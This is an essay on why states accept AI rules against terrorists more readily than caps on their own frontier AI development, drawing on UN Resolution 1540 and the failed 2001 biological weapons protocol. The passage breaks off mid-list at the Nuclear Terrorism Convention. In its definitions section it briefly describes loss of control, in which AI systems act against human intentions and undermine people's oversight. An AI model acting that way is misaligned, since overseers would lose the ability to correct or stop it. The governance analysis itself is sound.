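# Why states accept AI rules against terrorists more readily than limits on their own AI development

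## Two kinds of AI rule and why one is said to cost states more

Proposals for international rules on the gravest risks of artificial intelligence differ in whose conduct they restrain. A state can make it a crime to help a group design a pathogen with AI, and promise other countries that it will enforce the law. Or it can promise to cap its own AI training runs and let foreigners check that it complies. The criminal law restrains people the state already wants to stop, while the cap restrains the state itself, in a technology that its army and treasury both want. Several writers on AI governance argue, in one form or another, that governments will accept the criminal law much more readily than the cap because the cap takes more of their sovereignty.

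The criminal law is a misuse rule, meaning a rule that obliges states to stop non-state actors from using AI to cause mass harm. A non-state actor is a person or group acting without the lawful authority of any state, such as a terrorist group or a criminal gang. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 already imposes a similar duty for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. States have yet to settle what a misuse rule for AI should require. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by members of an unofficial US-Chinese dialogue on AI and security, suggests that the two countries agree on common guidelines for what models may output about cyberattacks, chemistry and biology. Otherwise a group that cannot get help from one country's models could use the other country's less restrictive ones, which Chan calls "safety arbitrage". Chan also suggests that the two governments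 share what they know about people who have tried to misuse models, and keep an emergency line open for cases such as a gang disguising its attack as the work of the other country.

A development limit is a rule that restricts how states, or developers under them, build frontier AI, in order to prevent loss of control. A cap on training runs is one example. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model can lose that status when better ones arrive. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also include danger in their definition, which refers to highly capable general-purpose systems that could threaten global security.

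Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, describes it similarly, as systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". It classifies this as a malfunction, separate from malicious use. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) collects several looser definitions, some based on people losing oversight and others on AI systems actively undermining it. The paper also argues that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. These differences are a practical problem for treaty negotiators, because governments that disagree about what they are preventing will also disagree about when a limit has worked. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*,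 adds that the signatories of a cap may fear quite different things, from rogue AI systems to engineered pandemics to unemployment.

Most proposed limits are based on training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Treaty drafters favor compute because chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, so outsiders can detect and count them. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals that had appeared since 2023 and found that their thresholds varied widely. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed 10²¹ FLOP, Tolga Bilge 10²³, Robert Trager and colleagues 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵. The EU's AI Act also uses 10²⁵, but to impose extra duties on models, not to forbid them. The proposals also differ in what happens above the threshold. Some would require audits, others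 would reserve the largest training runs for a single international laboratory, and Bilge's would prohibit all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵. A state that signed the strictest of these would therefore give up far more than one that signed the mildest. Finke points out that even under a low cap, models would keep improving through better data and algorithms.

### What a state gives up

Finke quotes a definition of sovereignty as a state's "complete autonomy and self-determination" in its internal and external affairs. Any treaty would reduce sovereignty in this sense. A more useful notion is sovereignty cost, which is the freedom of action, legal authority or secrecy that a state gives up by accepting a rule. A government may readily accept one of these losses and refuse another.

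Legal authority at home is a state's power to decide what its law is. Misuse rules affect this power because outsiders tell a parliament that it must criminalise something or regulate somebody, but the state still writes the statute, and its own police and courts apply it. Development limits affect legal authority too. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that an accord limiting what AI systems can do might also limit speech, and so press the United States to surrender First Amendment protections. This objection does not cleanly separate the two kinds of rule, because some misuse rules also restrict what a model may output, such as a rule that models must refuse certain questions about pathogens.

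The two kinds of rule differ more in how much they restrict a state's freedom to build what it wants. Zheng Lefeng, replying to Chan in the same collection, writes that the objective of US-Chinese cooperation on misuse is "not to constrain each other's AI development" but to keep the most dangerous capabilities away from non-state actors. A development limit does constrain that development, and McBride and Thierer think it would be "foolish for the United States to tie its own hands" in this way. An exit clause reduces the loss of freedom somewhat. Finke recommends letting a signatory withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, so that a state that sees an outsider catching up can still stay ahead. Four months is roughly how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far.

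Misuse rules can also limit states' freedom to develop AI, especially when they cover open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall these models after release and that users can remove their safeguards more easily than those of closed models. A misuse rule strict enough to deal with them would have to govern what developers may publish, which would begin to constrain industrial policy.

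States may also have to give up some secrecy so that outsiders can verify, or check, that they are keeping an agreement. Verification is more intrusive when it requires more access to sites, data, people or secrets. Under a misuse rule, a state can show much of its compliance by publishing its laws and reporting its prosecutions. For limits on AI systems themselves, McBride and Thierer expect that inspectors would need deep access to models, datasets and proprietary code, and they call it "highly unlikely" that states would grant it.

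The two kinds of rule also differ in who the suspect is. A terrorist cell hides from both governments, and each has reason to help the other find it. Under a development limit, each government suspects the other of cheating. Scher and Thiergart therefore design their checks to work against states that might spend billions of dollars on a secret AI project and billions more on fooling the inspectors.

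### The asymmetry claim in three parts

The asymmetry claim says that misuse rules cost states much less sovereignty than development limits and are therefore much easier to agree. It contains three statements, any of which could turn out false while the others hold:

1. State interests align on misuse.
2. Development limits need more intrusive checks than misuse rules do.
3. Development limits are therefore much harder to win.

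No single author seems to have put all three together in this form. The claim is an assembly of parts.

The explanation that states' interests align has the most support in print. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, write that "all nations have an interest in limiting the AI capabilities of terrorists". Qi Haotian, another contributor to the US-Chinese collection, says that preventing such harm is a matter of shared national security and no concession to a rival. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) goes further and finds that the major powers are beginning to agree on catastrophic risks in general. Its evidence consists of frameworks, guidance and laws that governments have adopted for themselves. For instance, China and the United Arab Emirates have published frameworks for frontier risks, and Brazil and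 South Korea have passed laws. These measures show that governments have similar worries, but not yet that they are willing to bind one another. The agreement may also be narrower than "all nations" suggests, because Hendrycks and colleagues count "small pariah states", which can hardly share the interest, among the rogue actors whom the rules should keep away from AI chips.

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) gives the fullest argument about monitoring and about why limits are hard to agree. It compares non-proliferation, which keeps a technology from spreading beyond those who have it, with verifiable limits on the leading powers themselves. It argues that non-proliferation is easier to set up, partly because it preserves the strong states' advantage. Non-proliferation is also easier to monitor, because tracking goods across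 borders is less invasive than inspecting activity inside a country. The paper finds no clear precedent for such limits, since there is no clear case of major powers agreeing to restrict the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute.

This supports the asymmetry claim only after an adjustment, because Emery-Xu and colleagues have in mind a regime that keeps AI from other states as well as from terrorists, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Such a regime appeals to great powers partly because it preserves their lead over everyone else. A rule aimed only at terrorists and criminals would not give them that advantage. It would also restrict other states less, since they would keep their right to build AI. Misuse rules may therefore be easier for small states to accept than non-proliferation and a little less tempting for large ones, so the historical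 record of non-proliferation is an imperfect guide to misuse rules.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue more bluntly against a voluntary moratorium. They say that militaries want the capabilities it would forbid, "making reciprocal restraint implausible", and that a treaty without verification would be toothless. They expect superpowers to restrain one another instead by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Inspections would have a later role, letting a state show that its data centres are not worth attacking.

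Fear can lead states to accept a rule despite its high sovereignty cost, so a high cost alone doesn't make a rule hard to win. Finke observes that states which signed nuclear treaties took the danger of nuclear war so seriously that they accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency they might otherwise have thought too expensive or too invasive. Finke assumes that governments ready to negotiate a cap on AI would take the danger of AI as seriously. Emery-Xu and colleagues, however, argue that the Agency's inspections fall mainly on regional powers, and that great powers have not submitted to anything as invasive. The record so far supports their view better. But the disagreement is about how frightened Washington and Beijing would have to be to accept a cap, and there is no past case of either government believing that its own research programme might escape its control.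 A government may also turn down a limit that would leave it better off, for fear that a rival would gain more.

The asymmetry claim is about which rule is politically harder for states to accept, not which danger is greater, so people with opposite views of the risks can hold it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) regard loss of control as the default outcome if companies soon build AI that far surpasses people, and they favour an internationally coordinated halt. But their table of pros and cons lists the halt as "difficult to implement". McBride and Thierer doubt that AI will produce any new chemical or biological threats, and they too think that states will not open their models to inspection. If Barnett and Scher are right about the danger, the rule that states are less willing to accept is also the one that people most need.

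### Companies stand between the treaty and the state

The example of state A capping its own training runs omits companies, which build most frontier AI. A company that trains models lawfully is not a non-state actor in the sense relevant to misuse rules, although Emery-Xu and colleagues use the term for firms when they say that non-state actors are running today's potential Manhattan Projects. They see this as an opportunity because states are notorious for breaking treaties, whereas firms must operate under some country's laws. Even countries that lag in the technology can fine a multinational billions of dollars.

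A development limit can therefore bind private actors first. A government agrees to the limit, requires its companies to comply as a condition of doing business, and postpones the question of limiting its own military projects. The burden on the state then looks much closer to that of a misuse rule, since governments routinely regulate companies.

States still give something up when a rule binds only AI companies, because governments do not regard these companies as ordinary. McBride and Thierer treat American firms' lead in AI as part of national security, and anyone who shares that view will see a limit on the firms as a limit on the country. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that states may try to catch up with the firms once they notice how far behind they are. A rule that binds only companies would then miss part of the frontier.

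Before the presidents of the United States and China met in September 2026, American officials floated a version of the company route, in which AI labs in both countries would be asked to "police themselves" and share information, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) record in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments did announce a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sides on the terms. Neither measure requires anyone to change a law, shrink a training run or open a data centre to inspectors.

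## How Resolution 1540 makes states police non-state actors

Resolution 1540 is the closest thing to a misuse rule already in force, and unlike the arrangements of September 2026, it requires governments to change their laws. The UN Security Council's fifteen members adopted it unanimously on 28 April 2004, ordering all 191 UN member states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors.

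A treaty binds only the states that join it. The Security Council avoided this limit by adopting Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to international peace and lets the Council impose duties on every member. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* notes that a Council resolution needs nine votes and no veto from the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States). The 176 UN members not on the Council had no vote.

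### Three duties and a definition

Resolution 1540 places three major obligations on states, according to a 2004 briefing by Chatham House, a London think tank. Under the first, a state must not support non-state actors who try to develop, acquire, move or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them. Under the second, it must "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" that forbid non-state actors to do these things. The laws must also cover attempts, complicity, assistance and financing. A country where it is legal to raise money for a nerve agent is therefore in breach, even if nobody there has tried to do so.

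The third duty involves the most work. States must set up domestic controls over the weapons and over "related materials", and the resolution lists four kinds:

- measures to account for sensitive items and secure them in production, use, storage and transport
- physical protection
- border controls and policing against smuggling and illegal brokering
- controls on exports and goods in transit, including the money and services behind a shipment, with penalties for violations

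*Domestic Controls* (2024), an issue of a journal about the resolution from the UN research institute UNICRI, describes the first two as protection throughout an item's life cycle.

These three paragraphs begin with "decides", which makes them binding. Elsewhere the Council only "calls upon" states, for example to draw up control lists where necessary and to inform industry of its obligations. It uses this weaker verb even when requesting a report within six months. Pakistan, a Council member in 2004, cared enough about the distinction to have the binding paragraphs grouped together.

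Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as anyone acting without a state's "lawful authority", whatever their motive. Datan (2005) points out in *Security Council Resolution 1540* that the text therefore doesn't rely on a definition of "terrorist", which governments have never agreed on. The definition covers a smuggler who only wants money and a government scientist who sells secrets on the side. Negotiators had such a scientist in mind, the Pakistani physicist A. Q. Khan, who had confessed on television in February 2004 to running a network that supplied other states' nuclear programmes. Khan's customers were governments, so a rule against private suppliers also made it harder for states to buy a bomb.

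The same definition excludes anyone who builds weapons on a government's orders. A technician at an American or Chinese warhead plant acts under lawful authority, so the resolution does not restrict that work.

### Why the powerful states could afford it

The powerful states gave up little freedom of action, because nothing in the resolution requires a nuclear power to dismantle, cap or declare any weapons. Under paragraph 5, the resolution also does not change states' rights and obligations under the existing nuclear, chemical and biological treaties. Spain, one of the sponsors, said at the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004) that the draft would "in no way" make states with such weapons disarm any faster.

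The resolution also required very little openness. It contains no inspections, and states report on themselves. The record of the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004) shows that Germany regretted after the vote that the sponsors had found no room for explicit language on verification. Pakistan voted for the resolution, then told the Council that it would accept no demand for access to its nuclear facilities, "much less inspections". Because the resolution required no access, states did not have to settle this disagreement.

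Many governments had already passed most of the laws that Resolution 1540 required. Pakistan said it met most of the requirements, and Argentina and Brazil described similar controls. Britain told the UN Security Council that states with strong laws might need no new measures. France stressed that the Council set goals and left each state to choose its own penalties and regulations.

The drafters had also removed some of the parts that states would have found harder to accept. According to Datan, the text began mainly as a plan to counter proliferation and became a code of conduct that the five permanent members could agree on. China got a reference to interdiction (intercepting suspect shipments) deleted. Pakistan welcomed the word "henceforth" in the preamble, which it read as a promise that the resolution would not apply retroactively. This mattered to Pakistan because its most famous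 scientist had confessed weeks earlier to spreading nuclear technology.

The resolution also benefited members of the main weapons treaties. New Zealand observed that it would restrain states that had deliberately stayed outside those treaties. It would therefore extend some of the members' obligations to countries that had refused them, without further burdening the members.

The bargain looked worse to small countries. The Philippines, a co-sponsor of the text, opened the debate by saying that a country with no such weapons has "nothing to proliferate" but bears the same duties as one that can make them. It added that the measures targeted non-state actors but states had to carry them out.

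### The objections of 2004

The five permanent members negotiated among themselves for months before they showed the draft to others. *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, an account by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, traces the idea to a speech by President George W. Bush in September 2003 and says an American draft circulated in December. Germany said the sponsors had spent six months discussing the draft among themselves and four weeks improving it with everyone else. Six countries outside the permanent five then asked for a public debate, which had about 50 speakers on 22 April, according to UN News' *Threats from non-state users of WMDs discussed in UN Security Council* (2004).

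The objectors shared the aim of keeping these weapons from terrorists, but many disputed the Council's right to legislate. Iran told the UN Security Council that the Charter gave it no authority to act as a "global legislature" that imposes duties on states without their participation. Indonesia said that states can only take on legal obligations voluntarily. India complained that the Council wanted both to define the rules and to monitor them, and asked "who will monitor the monitors?" In the afternoon session of the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), Egypt made a similar argument about the Charter. Mexico worried about the precedent for "other new issues on the world agenda", a category that now includes AI.

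The sponsors answered mainly that the matter was urgent. Britain argued that only the Council could act with enough speed and authority, since nobody knew how long a treaty would take or whether negotiators would ever finish one. Singapore, which was not on the Council, agreed that a treaty would be ideal but said there was no time for one. The sponsors could also cite Resolution 1373 of 2001, in which the Council had already imposed general counter-terrorism duties on all states.

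Spain, however, conceded the main point when it said that the Council was "legislating for the entire international community". Algeria and Switzerland thought this was tolerable as an exception. The legal objection was therefore stronger after the debate than the sponsors' replies suggest, and the resolution passed because enough governments thought the danger was serious enough to overlook the objection.

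A year after the invasion of Iraq, some states also feared that invoking Chapter VII, which covers sanctions and the use of force, would give some power an excuse to attack. Cuba said that a state might treat the resolution as advance permission to use force on the mere suspicion of a weapons programme. Brazil and Algeria proposed limiting the Chapter VII reference to the first three paragraphs, and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, wanted no reference at all. The sponsors kept the reference but repeatedly stated on record that the resolution did not authorise enforcement, which would require a new Council decision.

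Many states also objected that the resolution contained almost nothing on disarmament. South Africa, Peru, Cuba and the Non-Aligned Movement argued that terrorists can steal only weapons that somebody has built, so the surest protection is to destroy those weapons. Under the older treaties, countries without nuclear weapons had promised never to acquire them, and the nuclear powers had promised to disarm. These states thought the Council was undermining that bargain by tightening only the first promise.

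Britain replied that bringing in too many other issues would risk deadlock. The sponsors accepted a mention of disarmament in the preamble, which Iran dismissed as "cosmetic and rhetorical". They kept the rule on non-state actors separate from limits on states because they believed that combining them would make both fail, and the outcome gives no reason to think they were wrong.

The last group of complaints was practical. South Africa warned that controls on materials with both peaceful and military uses could reach hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics. It also said that officials need a list to know "exactly what to control", and the draft had none. Peru and Malaysia also complained about vagueness. Pakistan worried instead that countries would have to follow the lists of supplier clubs that had never admitted them.

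Egypt said that many states would need technical and material help, and that it was dangerous to use Chapter VII for problems beyond a government's control. Kazakhstan wanted detection equipment for its long borders. The adopted text invites richer states to offer assistance, and the United States told the UN Security Council that it was ready to help. But no state has to provide assistance, and no common list was ever attached to the text.

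Several states that had objected to the draft resolution later supported it. India expressed its support five days after criticizing the draft, according to the UN library's summary of *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India* (2004). Pakistan said it voted in favor because the draft had gone through three rounds of revision.

Still, the 15–0 vote is weaker evidence than it appears that states easily agree on misuse rules. It shows that the permanent members could agree and persuade ten other governments. No one knows how many parliaments would have ratified a treaty with the same content, because the sponsors chose a procedure that did not require ratification.

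### Experts who must wait for an invitation

The resolution created a committee of all fifteen Council members. It works by consensus, so any member can block a finding against itself or a friendly state. States send the committee reports on their laws and controls. Experts have broken the resolution's duties into a matrix of separate measures that a state's actions can be compared against. The Stimson Center credits the matrix with helping governments understand what the resolution's general wording requires.

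A group of experts, formally established in 2011, supports the committee. The Stimson Center notes that, unusually, the experts have no agreed mandate to approach a state unprompted, so they cannot raise the matter if a government's report describes an export control law that nobody enforces. They help states that ask, for instance by drafting a plan or finding a donor. Some states have requested peer reviews, as Belarus, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan did together in 2017, but these are rarer than under more specialised nuclear security agreements.

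Council members have long disagreed about how independent the experts should be and whether they should only assist states, also monitor what states have done, or go further and judge it. Restricting the experts' role causes practical problems. They cannot tell a state which gap to close first, since all parts of the resolution officially carry equal weight and the committee has no system for ranking risks. A small country with one export official and a large one with dozens of chemical plants therefore face the same unranked list of obligations. In 2011 the Council asked the committee to consider producing a technical reference guide, but the committee never produced one.

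### What the reports show

The resolution has done well on its most visible measure, the number of states that have submitted a first report. The chair of the 1540 Committee told the Security Council in March 2023 that 185 states had done so and eight had not. That total was the same as in March 2022, when the committee said Mozambique had become the 185th.

A first report may describe laws that a state already has or only intends to pass, so the 185 reports don't show how many states have working systems. Fewer states have taken the next step of submitting a voluntary action plan. The committee had plans from 38 states in March 2023, while the Stimson Center gives a figure of 47. A 2020 survey of the officials whom governments had named as contact points reached 105 of 123 countries. Only 34 replied, and many of them said they found reporting difficult or were unsure of their role.

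The gaps largely follow wealth and region. In the UNICRI journal, officials and advisers from the American and European assistance programmes report that Qatar passed a law on strategic trade controls in 2024, twenty years after the resolution, and that Moldova had also recently passed one. Kenya, Vietnam, the Maldives, Tunisia and Chile were still working towards a legal framework, and the Vietnamese draft had reached its seventh workshop. The European programme alone has assisted 53 countries. The officials and advisers have an interest in showing progress, so their list of unfinished laws is more convincing.

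States were already raising these difficulties at a Council debate in 2007. According to Reaching Critical Will, South Africa, Indonesia, El Salvador, Pakistan and Peru said that reporting was hard for small states, while Japan and Pakistan thought the committee had reached the limit of the help it could give. Poor countries also have to divide their few lawyers between this resolution, several treaties and the export control regimes, many of which overlap. A rule that takes away little of a state's sovereignty can therefore still require a good deal of administrative work.

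None of this has turned governments against the resolution. In November 2022, nine months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council agreed to extend the committee for ten years, to 30 November 2032 (WorldECR, *Resolution 1540 renewal 'shows Security Council flexibility'*, 2022). The extension is good evidence that rivals can keep cooperating against non-state actors when they cooperate on little else, although the committee they renewed cannot inspect them.

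The renewal also bears out a suspicion from 2004 that the committee would outlast its original term. Resolution 1540 set it up for no more than two years, and Pakistan said at the time that the sponsors had described it as temporary, but by 2032 it will have existed for twenty-eight years.

### What an AI version would control

Punzi and Nicolini have both proposed extending the resolution to AI, but with different dangers in mind. Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, wants it to cover AI's influence on the development and spread of weapons of mass destruction. Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, is more concerned with AI-enabled weapons themselves, such as the autonomous drones seen in Libya, and would either amend the resolution or have the Council adopt a separate one on emerging technologies.

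Resolution 1540 already covers some misuse of AI by non-state actors. Its definition of "means of delivery" includes unmanned systems specially designed to carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, so, as Punzi says, it covers an autonomous drone built for that purpose. More importantly, the duty to criminalise applies whatever tools the criminal uses. Somebody who designs a pathogen weapon with a chatbot is developing a biological weapon, and states must already have a law against that. An AI version of the resolution would matter mainly because it would require states to control AI models before anyone misuses them.

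Resolution 1540 appears to cover dual-use technology, meaning technology with both peaceful and harmful applications. Punzi argues that it seems to leave this technology out because its provisions refer to specific weapons purposes, but that reading is hard to reconcile with the text. "Related materials" include equipment and technology that "could be used" to design or produce nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, provided that they appear on a national control list or fall under a relevant treaty or arrangement. South Africa complained in 2004 because the resolution covered dual-use items, and the European assistance programme described in the UNICRI journal uses "dual-use" as its usual term for the items it helps countries control.

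The third duty covers an AI model only once somebody has put it on a control list. A government could arguably bring a model within the existing resolution by adding it to its own list, at least if the model could help with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A model that is dangerous only because it can attack power grids would remain outside the resolution.

Punzi also counts generative AI among possible weapons of mass destruction because it can spread deception and destabilise politics. Including these uses in a misuse rule would be a mistake because governments disagree about what counts as political manipulation, and some would welcome a duty to suppress it. The 2004 negotiators reached agreement partly because they all knew what counted as a nerve agent.

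Nicolini's drones raise a different difficulty because states buy and use these weapons themselves. A rule would again depend on the test of lawful authority and would let armies keep them. That might make the rule easier to pass, but it would also revive the complaint about disarmament, this time from countries that want autonomous weapons banned for everybody.

### Why a model is harder to list than a material

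The four controls in paragraph 3 of Resolution 1540 suit physical materials better than AI models. Accounting can reveal a theft of plutonium because some of the stock is missing, but it would not reveal that someone had copied a model, because the original stays in place. Physical protection can help while a model stays in a few data centres, but Nicolini notes that models "can be copied, transferred, or leaked globally at minimal cost". Border officers have no shipment to inspect when a model is sent electronically. Once a developer has published an open-weight model, anyone can download it, so export licensing no longer restricts who gets it.

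Export controls adapt best to AI, since governments already apply them to designs and technical advice. The Stimson Center describes a German and UN initiative, begun in 2023, to give universities and regulators usable guidance on transfers of intangible technology. But know-how has always been the weak point of such controls, because people carry it in their heads and share it in conversation, and much of what a weapons maker needs to know is ordinary biology or chemistry.

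The list would also be hard to write. A chemical has a formula and a centrifuge part has dimensions, so a customs service in any country can check an item against an entry. An entry for an AI model could specify an amount of training compute, as the proposed development limits do, but a small model trained on biological data may be more useful to a poisoner than a much larger general one. It could instead specify a capability, such as giving expert help with a pathogen, but somebody would then have to test every model and retest it when users modify it. Nicolini adds that it is hard to tell benign from malicious intent, and that private companies lead the field.

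South Africa's delegate pointed out in 2004 that terrorist organisations apply for export licences through front companies. Even with a perfect list, officials will approve the sale unless someone passes them intelligence about the real buyer. With AI, the buyer may be someone using a stolen credit card. Chan's proposal that the United States and China share information about people who try to misuse models addresses this problem more directly than a list would.

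The Council could repeat its 2004 approach and require "appropriate effective" controls on dangerous models without specifying which models or which controls. Such a text would be easy to agree to, but it would leave room for the safety arbitrage that Chan describes, since some governments might accept controls that others consider too weak.

A stricter text on AI would place the main burden on different states than Resolution 1540 did. In 2004 the permanent members already had most of the required laws, and much of the new work fell on countries with little material to control. Frontier AI developers are concentrated in the United States and China, so a requirement that developers secure their models would fall first on companies in two states that can veto it.

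## Rules on terrorists beside rules on states: biological and nuclear weapons

In 2001 President George W. Bush's administration refused a plan that would have let outsiders check whether states were obeying the ban on biological weapons. In 2003 and 2004 it pressed for Resolution 1540, which required every government to police terrorists. Because the same administration made both decisions and both concerned biological weapons, comparing them is about as close as arms control comes to a controlled experiment on whether states accept rules against terrorists more readily than limits on themselves.

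The ban itself dates from the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which forbids its members to have biological weapons. Article IV also requires them to "prohibit and prevent" certain acts, which means passing laws and regulations, according to UNODC's *The International Legal Framework against Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Terrorism* (2016), a UN training manual. But the convention has no verification measures, as Whitehair and Brugger note in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol, or supplementary treaty, to add them. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth, had turned a 343-page draft full of disputed wording into a 218-page compromise.

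### What the protocol would have required

Under Tóth's text, each member would have declared certain facilities, including those that worked with listed dangerous agents and those that did biodefence, which is research on protecting soldiers and civilians from biological attack. Inspectors would have made regular "transparency visits" to a sample of the declared sites, whether or not anyone suspected a violation. Facilities could have shielded information unrelated to the convention. The text also provided for a new international organisation and investigations of suspected weapons activity.

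The United States wanted some of these powers to be stronger. It thought investigators should be able to examine disease outbreaks that might come from a weapons programme, and it complained that other delegations were trying to restrict this. An outbreak investigation would probably have exposed few American secrets, because it starts with sick people rather than a list of laboratories.

### The American reasons

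On 25 July 2001, Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, told the other members that the United States could not support the text even with changes. Washington File, the State Department's news service, published the full speech as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001).

Mahley argued first that the protocol would not work, because inspectors would have too many sites to check. Companies make the immediate ingredients of chemical weapons in a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment. Governments can declare all of these plants, inspectors can visit each one repeatedly, and an undeclared plant is suspicious in itself. But almost any site that does a fair amount of biological work could be diverted to weapons. The United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. The protocol would have covered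 an almost random selection of them, and inspectors would have visited a random sample of that selection, mostly in countries unlikely to be making weapons. Mahley said Washington had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce useful, accurate or complete information.

Mahley also argued that the protocol would expose secrets. The United States had described a larger biodefence programme than any other participant, so it had more to lose. Declaring all biodefence work would make the risk to sensitive information "truly unbearable", but leaving some out would give cheats a place to hide. The protocol could also expose companies' secrets, because a plant's capacity shows how large its market is and the layout of its equipment may show why it is efficient. Mahley doubted that the shielding procedures would stop inspectors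 from inferring such things, and thought that a facility that used them heavily would attract false accusations.

Some of the objections had little to do with inspection. Other delegations wanted members to dissolve their separate export control groups once the protocol took effect, a demand the United States called "flatly unacceptable". *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says* (Kellerhals, 2001) lists export controls, biodefence and commercial information as the things Washington wanted to protect. Mahley added that parts of the text would stand in the way of Senate approval. The demands were so far apart that the talks might well have failed even if the United States had not refused.

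Several specialists thought the refusal was wrong. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called it "a huge mistake based on illogical assessments". The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, had warned in an editorial that rejection would be a "stunning mistake". James Leonard, a former American disarmament ambassador, told a congressional subcommittee two weeks before the speech that the protocol was clearly imperfect but would make the United States safer (Washington File, 2001).

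Other governments were more willing to continue with the protocol. On the day of Mahley's speech, India's ambassador said in *Statement by Ambassador Rakesh Sood* (Sood, 2001) that he still hoped to conclude it, and Mahley acknowledged that others had spoken in favour of the text. Many states were apparently willing to let inspectors visit their own facilities. The case is therefore better evidence about a leading power with a large secret programme than about states in general.

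### Twenty-five years later

The convention still has no verification system. In 2022, its members set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group's mandate includes "possible legally-binding measures", according to the United Nations' *The eighth session of the Working Group* (2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, said that creating the group had broken a 21-year deadlock and put verification back on the agenda.

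Progress since then has been slow. By the end of the group's August 2026 session, members had settled most of the wording of its draft report. But CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) shows that the passage on verification mainly lists topics that future discussions might cover. Governments are now negotiating over an agenda, although they had a complete draft treaty to consider in 2001.

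The group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged members to agree on the report that week so that the convention's 2027 review conference could consider it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. Bencini had warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have begun to wonder privately whether another forum would do better, CBW Events reports.

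### Does sovereignty cost explain the difference?

Fear of terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that October must explain a good part of Resolution 1540's success. Perhaps the Bush administration sponsored it because of this fear, and the resolution's lighter limits on sovereignty mattered little. But the fear can't explain the rejection of the protocol, which came seven weeks before the first attack. Although the attacks made biological weapons look more dangerous, they didn't bring the protocol back.

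Washington may already have preferred rules on individuals before the attacks. At a press conference on the day of the rejection, Mahley stressed that the convention's members still had to "create domestic structures" to punish anyone who did weapons work on their territory, according to Washington File (2001). That is close to the central duty of Resolution 1540. But Mahley was restating an obligation from 1972, so the remark is only modest evidence.

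The American claim that the protocol wouldn't catch cheats weakens the comparison more. If the claim was correct, even a government that didn't care about secrecy had a reason to refuse, because it would have gained nothing by accepting. The episode would then mostly show how hard biology is to inspect.

However, the administration did not hold Resolution 1540 to the same standard. It was willing to sponsor a rule without inspections when the rule placed little burden on the United States. Mahley's test for the protocol was whether its "utility outweighs its risk", and a rule with almost no risk can pass that test with very modest utility. The protocol's burden and its ineffectiveness probably both contributed to the American rejection in 2001, but the American statement does not show whether either would have been enough alone.

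Another weakness of the comparison is that the two rules differ in more than their targets. The United States had long accepted a ban on its own biological weapons, and Mahley reaffirmed that ban while rejecting the protocol. The United States refused to let others check its compliance. Resolution 1540 is aimed at terrorists rather than states and also has no inspectors, so the biological case alone cannot show which of these differences made it easier to accept.

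Pakistan's conduct suggests that inspection matters a great deal, and most where a state has something valuable to hide. Pakistan ruled out inspections of its own nuclear facilities. A year later, according to a UN press release, it called at the General Assembly for effective verification of the bans on chemical and biological weapons.

India at first preferred the protocol to Resolution 1540, the opposite of Washington's preference. It hoped to finish the protocol in 2001 but objected to the Security Council's lawmaking in 2004. A government that cares most about its legal authority may prefer an intrusive treaty it helped write to a mild rule that others impose. This is an exception to the asymmetry claim, though India accepted Resolution 1540 within days and never had to decide whether to ratify the protocol.

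### The Nuclear Terrorism Convention

The International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism comes closer to separating the question of who is bound from that of who is inspected. It provides for no inspections, and governments argued for years about whose conduct it should cover. Russia proposed it in 1998, and the General Assembly adopted it by consensus on 13 April 2005.

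The final text and a record of the last negotiations appear in the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee established by General Assembly resolution 51/210* (2005). Under Article 2, a person commits an offence by unlawfully and intentionally doing any of the following:

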